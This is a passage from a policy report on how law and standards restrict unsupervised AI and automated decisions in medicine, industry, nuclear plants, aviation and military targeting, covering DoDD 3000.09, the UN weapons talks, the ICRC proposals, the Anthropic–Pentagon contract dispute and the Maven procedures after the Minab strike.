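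Data protection law addresses unsupervised decisions more directly. It restricts significant decisions about a person that involve only automated processing, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines as decisions without "meaningful human involvement". A doctor's approval might not count as such involvement if the doctor approves everything without looking. The same Act loosened the restriction for most decisions but kept a stricter rule for those that use health data, which generally need the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

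### Safety functions in industry

In industry, the main restrictions come from technical standards, most importantly IEC 61508. Engineers choose a safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) by calculating how much protection a hazard needs. Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously once a year, and the company will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If the company adds an independent relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the shutdown function may fail once in 50, which is only SIL 1.

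A designer who wants to use AI can therefore rely on conventional equipment for most of the protection and much less on the learned system. The 2010 edition of the standard lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it for SIL 1. The entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, and a developer may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it in writing and the assessor agrees. The entry is therefore not a ban on AI in safety functions, though people sometimes cite it as one.

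The rest of the standard is the greater obstacle, because it requires developers to write a specification, trace each requirement through the design and review the code, which they cannot do in the same way for a trained network. The committee was still drafting a third edition in 2025. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can cover them, and by whether they can make decisions within a safety function or only influence one indirectly. It gives engineers a common vocabulary but imposes no requirements.

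### Nuclear plants, aircraft and control rooms

Nuclear regulators have not banned AI either. In Britain, a plant's operator must satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation that its safety equipment is adequate, whatever technology it uses. In a study for the regulator, Adelard largely set aside systems that keep learning in service, because the operator would have to show that every possible change in their behaviour was safe, which is unlikely to be feasible. Adelard expects AI to be easier to justify for design and maintenance, where people can check the output before it affects the plant. British, Canadian and American regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications in September 2024, but it sets out considerations for developers and creates no new duties.

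In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI that helps a person or works in a team with one, and more autonomous systems will be covered later. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk duties into account when it writes aviation rules, rather than applying those duties directly to aircraft. An aircraft maker will therefore deal with one regulator and one approval process.

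Factories, pipelines and power grids use operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published guidance on adding AI to these systems. They advised that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. They also recommended that operators keep a person responsible for important decisions, limit the AI's access to the control network, and ensure the plant can fail safely and run without the AI. This is the clearest official warning of the period against unsupervised language models in industry, but it is not legally binding.

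### Which rule fits which failure

| Instrument | Current example | Earlier failure it fits | Failure it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Illinois's ban on AI therapy | None of the main medical or industrial cases | Panama, where physicists used the output |
| Prior approval | FDA authorisation of sepsis alarms | Epic's sepsis model | North Staffordshire, where the software was right |
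| Required human review | California's rule on denying care | None, since people already reviewed the output | Ohio, where operators trusted silent alarms |
| Technical limits | Alarm monitors in grid control rooms | FirstEnergy's stalled alarms | Any fault for which nobody set a limit |
| Incident reporting | FDA reports on devices | Therac-25 | Sheffield, until someone noticed |
| Liability | The EU's new product liability rules | Panama | Errors that harm people without their knowledge |

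The AI Act would not have covered most of these cases even if it had been in force. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which include many expert systems. It does not apply to ordinary programs that follow fixed instructions, like those in Panama, Sheffield and Ohio. Device law covers the two medical programs because it depends on what software is for, not how it works.

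Prior approval would have been most useful for Epic's model. An assessor could have required a test at hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and agreed on a definition of sepsis beforehand. Approval is less useful when the danger comes from how people use the software. An assessor of the Panamanian planning system might have tried five blocks and found that the program rejected them, but would have found the fatal error only by thinking to trace them all as one loop. Approval also covers a particular version. An FDA policy finalized in 2024 lets the makers of AI devices obtain approval in advance for specified updates, which saves time but requires the agency to judge how a model will change before anyone has trained the new version.

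The clearest case of a rule that addresses a past failure is a mandatory NERC standard for the electric grid. Since 2018 it has required grid operators in North America to have a monitor that tells control room staff when the alarm processor fails, a warning that FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. The standard applies to any alarm software, whether it uses hand-written rules or a trained model, and an inspector can check compliance. However, it took effect fifteen years after the failure and protects against only one fault.

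Hospitals had no federal duty to report injuries from medical devices when the Therac-25 overdoses began in 1985, and Congress did not create one until 1990. With a report on the Georgia accident, the FDA might have connected it with the one in Ontario.

Liability can apply even when regulators have required nothing. In 2003 Fox and Thomson could find no case that settled who was responsible for bad advice from a decision support system. Their legal advice was that a supplier would almost certainly owe a duty of care to patients and clinicians, and that disclaimers would offer limited protection. They hoped that developers would adopt good engineering practice before the courts imposed it.

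European law will become clearer under a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for injuries caused by defects, even without negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume the defect exists unless the company rebuts the presumption. A patient harmed by a drug could therefore receive compensation even if no engineer could explain why a network had recommended it. The patient would still have to know that software was involved. The directive would have been little help in North Staffordshire, because the staff, not the program, made the error.

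## What do current rules restrict in military use?

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces follow other rules. Nearly all of those rules, and most proposed ones, concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They largely do not cover software that recommends targets to a person.

A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds is an autonomous weapon. A program that lists 100 buildings for an officer to approve is not, because the officer makes the final selection, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each building and one of them may be a school. Maven at Minab, and Lavender as Israeli officers described it, resemble this program.

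One argument for this line is that a rule for every program that informs an attack would also cover mapping and weather software. Another is that a person who approves a target can be held responsible for it afterwards. But Borenstein's 1989 objection applies here, since a person who always follows the computer's advice adds little protection.

The laws of war apply to attacks planned with decision support software. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever tools they use. Many states must also check that any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" is lawful before using it, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as one.

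### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09). The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

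Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who decides when and where to release a weapon may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon finds its own targets. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". After the revision, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

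The flexible wording makes some sense, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs less human involvement than a weapon that targets people. But the wording sets no minimum, so it's hard to show that anyone has breached the rule.

The directive's firmest requirement is that senior officials review a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, the reviewers must establish that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon needs testing again. The deputy secretary can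 waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

Lawfare reports that the purpose of the review was unclear under the 2012 version, and that some Pentagon leaders treated it as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

The table applies the 2023 text to four kinds of system.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Autonomous weapon | Required |
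| Patriot defending a base in auto-fire mode | Autonomous weapon under an operator's supervision | Exempt if used for local defence against sudden or massed attack |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Maven recommending buildings to staff | Generally read as outside the directive, since it is not a weapon | None |

The exemption for Patriot accounts for missiles that may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, but Patriot systems killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon point out possible targets to its operator without a senior review, and it does not apply to systems that are not weapons, including those that only make recommendations.

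In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this reading is out of date. Software can combine sensor data, assign targets and direct many drones, so it may make the lethal decision while the drone carries it out. They want the directive to cover any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close one loophole but still leave out programs whose recommendations need an officer's approval. Their main concern is getting the United States to field such software faster, with better evaluation.

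### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

The memorandum is broader than the directive in that it covers all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt, which would include software that only recommends targets. This AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That correction can come too late for people killed in a strike, and the memorandum sets no minimum for how carefully a person must check a target before the strike.

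The Pentagon has also had trouble applying its existing guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials acknowledged AI projects did not always closely follow the guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

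The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027 and that officials plan to choose its commander by 7 January. Congress may also impose its own rules. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

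### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so they can act early. But they decide by consensus, so each of the 128 parties has a veto.

Support for new rules has been overwhelming in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. Russia opposed all three. The resolutions called for consultations and further work towards an agreement, but do not bind states. A separate resolution in December 2024 dealt with military AI more widely, which brought decision support into the discussion.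 It led to an exchange of views but no restrictions.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the best chance so far to begin negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A rival proposal with majority support set a deadline of 2028.

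*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, marking them as not agreed. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Overnight this became a protocol, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

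Russia argues that existing law is enough. Its delegation reportedly told others it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States also worked to weaken the text, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from both countries. Under President Biden, the United States had promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI instead of a treaty. The declaration addresses decision support and asks states to train personnel to resist automation bias, but it has no means of enforcement.

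China has supported a ban in principle, though on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having five features, including no human involvement at any stage and no way to stop them once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would do little to restrict China.

States that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such talks would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country has joined those two treaties. A treaty without them could still pressure manufacturers and allies. It would probably do little to restrict software that recommends targets, though, because the Geneva drafts concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The director of Stop Killer Robots complained after the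 conference that armed forces were already using "AI in the targeting cycle", but even a successful negotiation might well have left much of that use unrestricted.

### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made separate proposals for weapons and for decision support. For weapons, it recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous systems whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others, such as systems that intercept missiles, with limits on their targets, where and for how long they operate, and the situations in which armed forces use them. People would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

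The first ban matches the narrower version of Thompson's argument, since it applies when nobody can know beforehand what a system will do. The second would apply however accurate the weapon was, because the ICRC considers it wrong to leave a decision to kill a person to a machine.

The ICRC wants decision support software to assist human judgment without replacing it. It urges armed forces to train users, give them enough time, and have them check the output against other sources. Supervision worked best under similar conditions in the medical trials. But these are recommendations for how armed forces should follow existing law, whereas for weapons the ICRC proposes new binding rules.

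### Nuclear decisions

Thompson's group argued in 1984 against letting computers launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting, but it is a political commitment with no means of verification.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it is less clear what they agreed (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026; Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

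| Source | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In both governments' written accounts |
| China, 2026 | Keeping AI "always under human control" | In China's account of the talks |
| Trump, 2026 | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are needed | Reported by Trump, without details |
| US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 2026 | Human involvement in all military decisions made with AI | Reported by Bessent, and in no written statement released after the talks |

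Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 commitment, including the choice of targets in a conventional war. But it would require only "involvement", which is weaker than "control". The strike on Minab would have met that requirement, because staff were involved in it.

The 2024 commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the systems that warn of an attack. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from warning computers that could not launch weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president had eight minutes to respond, the commitment would still be met because the president would control the decision.

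American policy once went further. A framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which seems to include this rule. The rescission does not mean the United States plans to automate such decisions. A law passed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and the June memorandum called for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement. But the public rules now place fewer limits on using AI to inform the president's decisions.

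### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also restrict military use through their contracts. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI suppliers permit any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them.

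The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and military commanders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that restricts defence contractors' use of its products. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

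Both sides had a reasonable point. A supplier often knows a model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and no testing of the kind described earlier had shown that a language model could safely choose targets alone. The existing directive did not settle the matter, because it permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. On the other hand, rules set by contract vary by supplier, and the government can buy from a company with fewer objections, so one supplier's refusal may not prevent the use it objects to.

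Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have kept Claude out of targeting. Central Command reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. People still chose the targets, so the system was not a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's terms therefore left much the same gap as the directive and the UN drafts.

The June memorandum favored the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the rule on contracts is widely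 seen as a response to the dispute, which was still in the courts in June 2026. Puresource News, an unsigned news site, reports that the government had meanwhile allowed the National Security Agency to use Anthropic's Mythos model under a waiver.

Soldiers need to know that their software will not stop working during an operation. But the rule could also delay a safety measure. If a supplier discovered that an update had made its model misread civilian buildings, it would need the government's approval before withdrawing or materially changing the model.

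### Targeting procedures after Minab

Central Command's procedures apply more directly to software like Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report, the command tightened these procedures after the Minab school strike and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and must do more to review and refresh planned targets before a strike.

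The best argument for this response is the number of targets. If an analyst spent half an hour rechecking each of the 13,000 targets from the first month of the war, the work would take 6,500 hours, or more than three years for one person working full time. Some targeting experts favour comparing targets with public maps, and software can do this and leave only the doubtful records to a person. Public information is also partly independent of the military database, so this check is more useful than one that relies on the same database.

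But people reportedly ignored the software's warnings before the Minab strike, and more warnings could make this worse. Suppose 13 of the 13,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 660 targets, of which only about 12 would be wrong. Analysts who find nothing wrong with dozens of flagged targets in a row may start dismissing the flags, especially if commanders want the list quickly. The software would also miss one or two wrong targets, and staff might trust those more because it had checked them.

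The changes also leave the original record in place. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so an error that one analyst catches could return in another list unless someone corrects the source. This limit is reasonable because software that could rewrite those records might also spread its own mistakes. The Pentagon stresses that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on every strike, but Maven was also advisory in February, when this arrangement failed.

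Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that old intelligence will lead to deadly errors. The Pentagon could test the new checks by planting known mistakes, such as schools labelled as bases, in practice target lists and counting how many reach the final list. It has published no such results. Central Command could relax its procedures when it next needs targets quickly, because neither the directive nor any treaty requires it to keep them.
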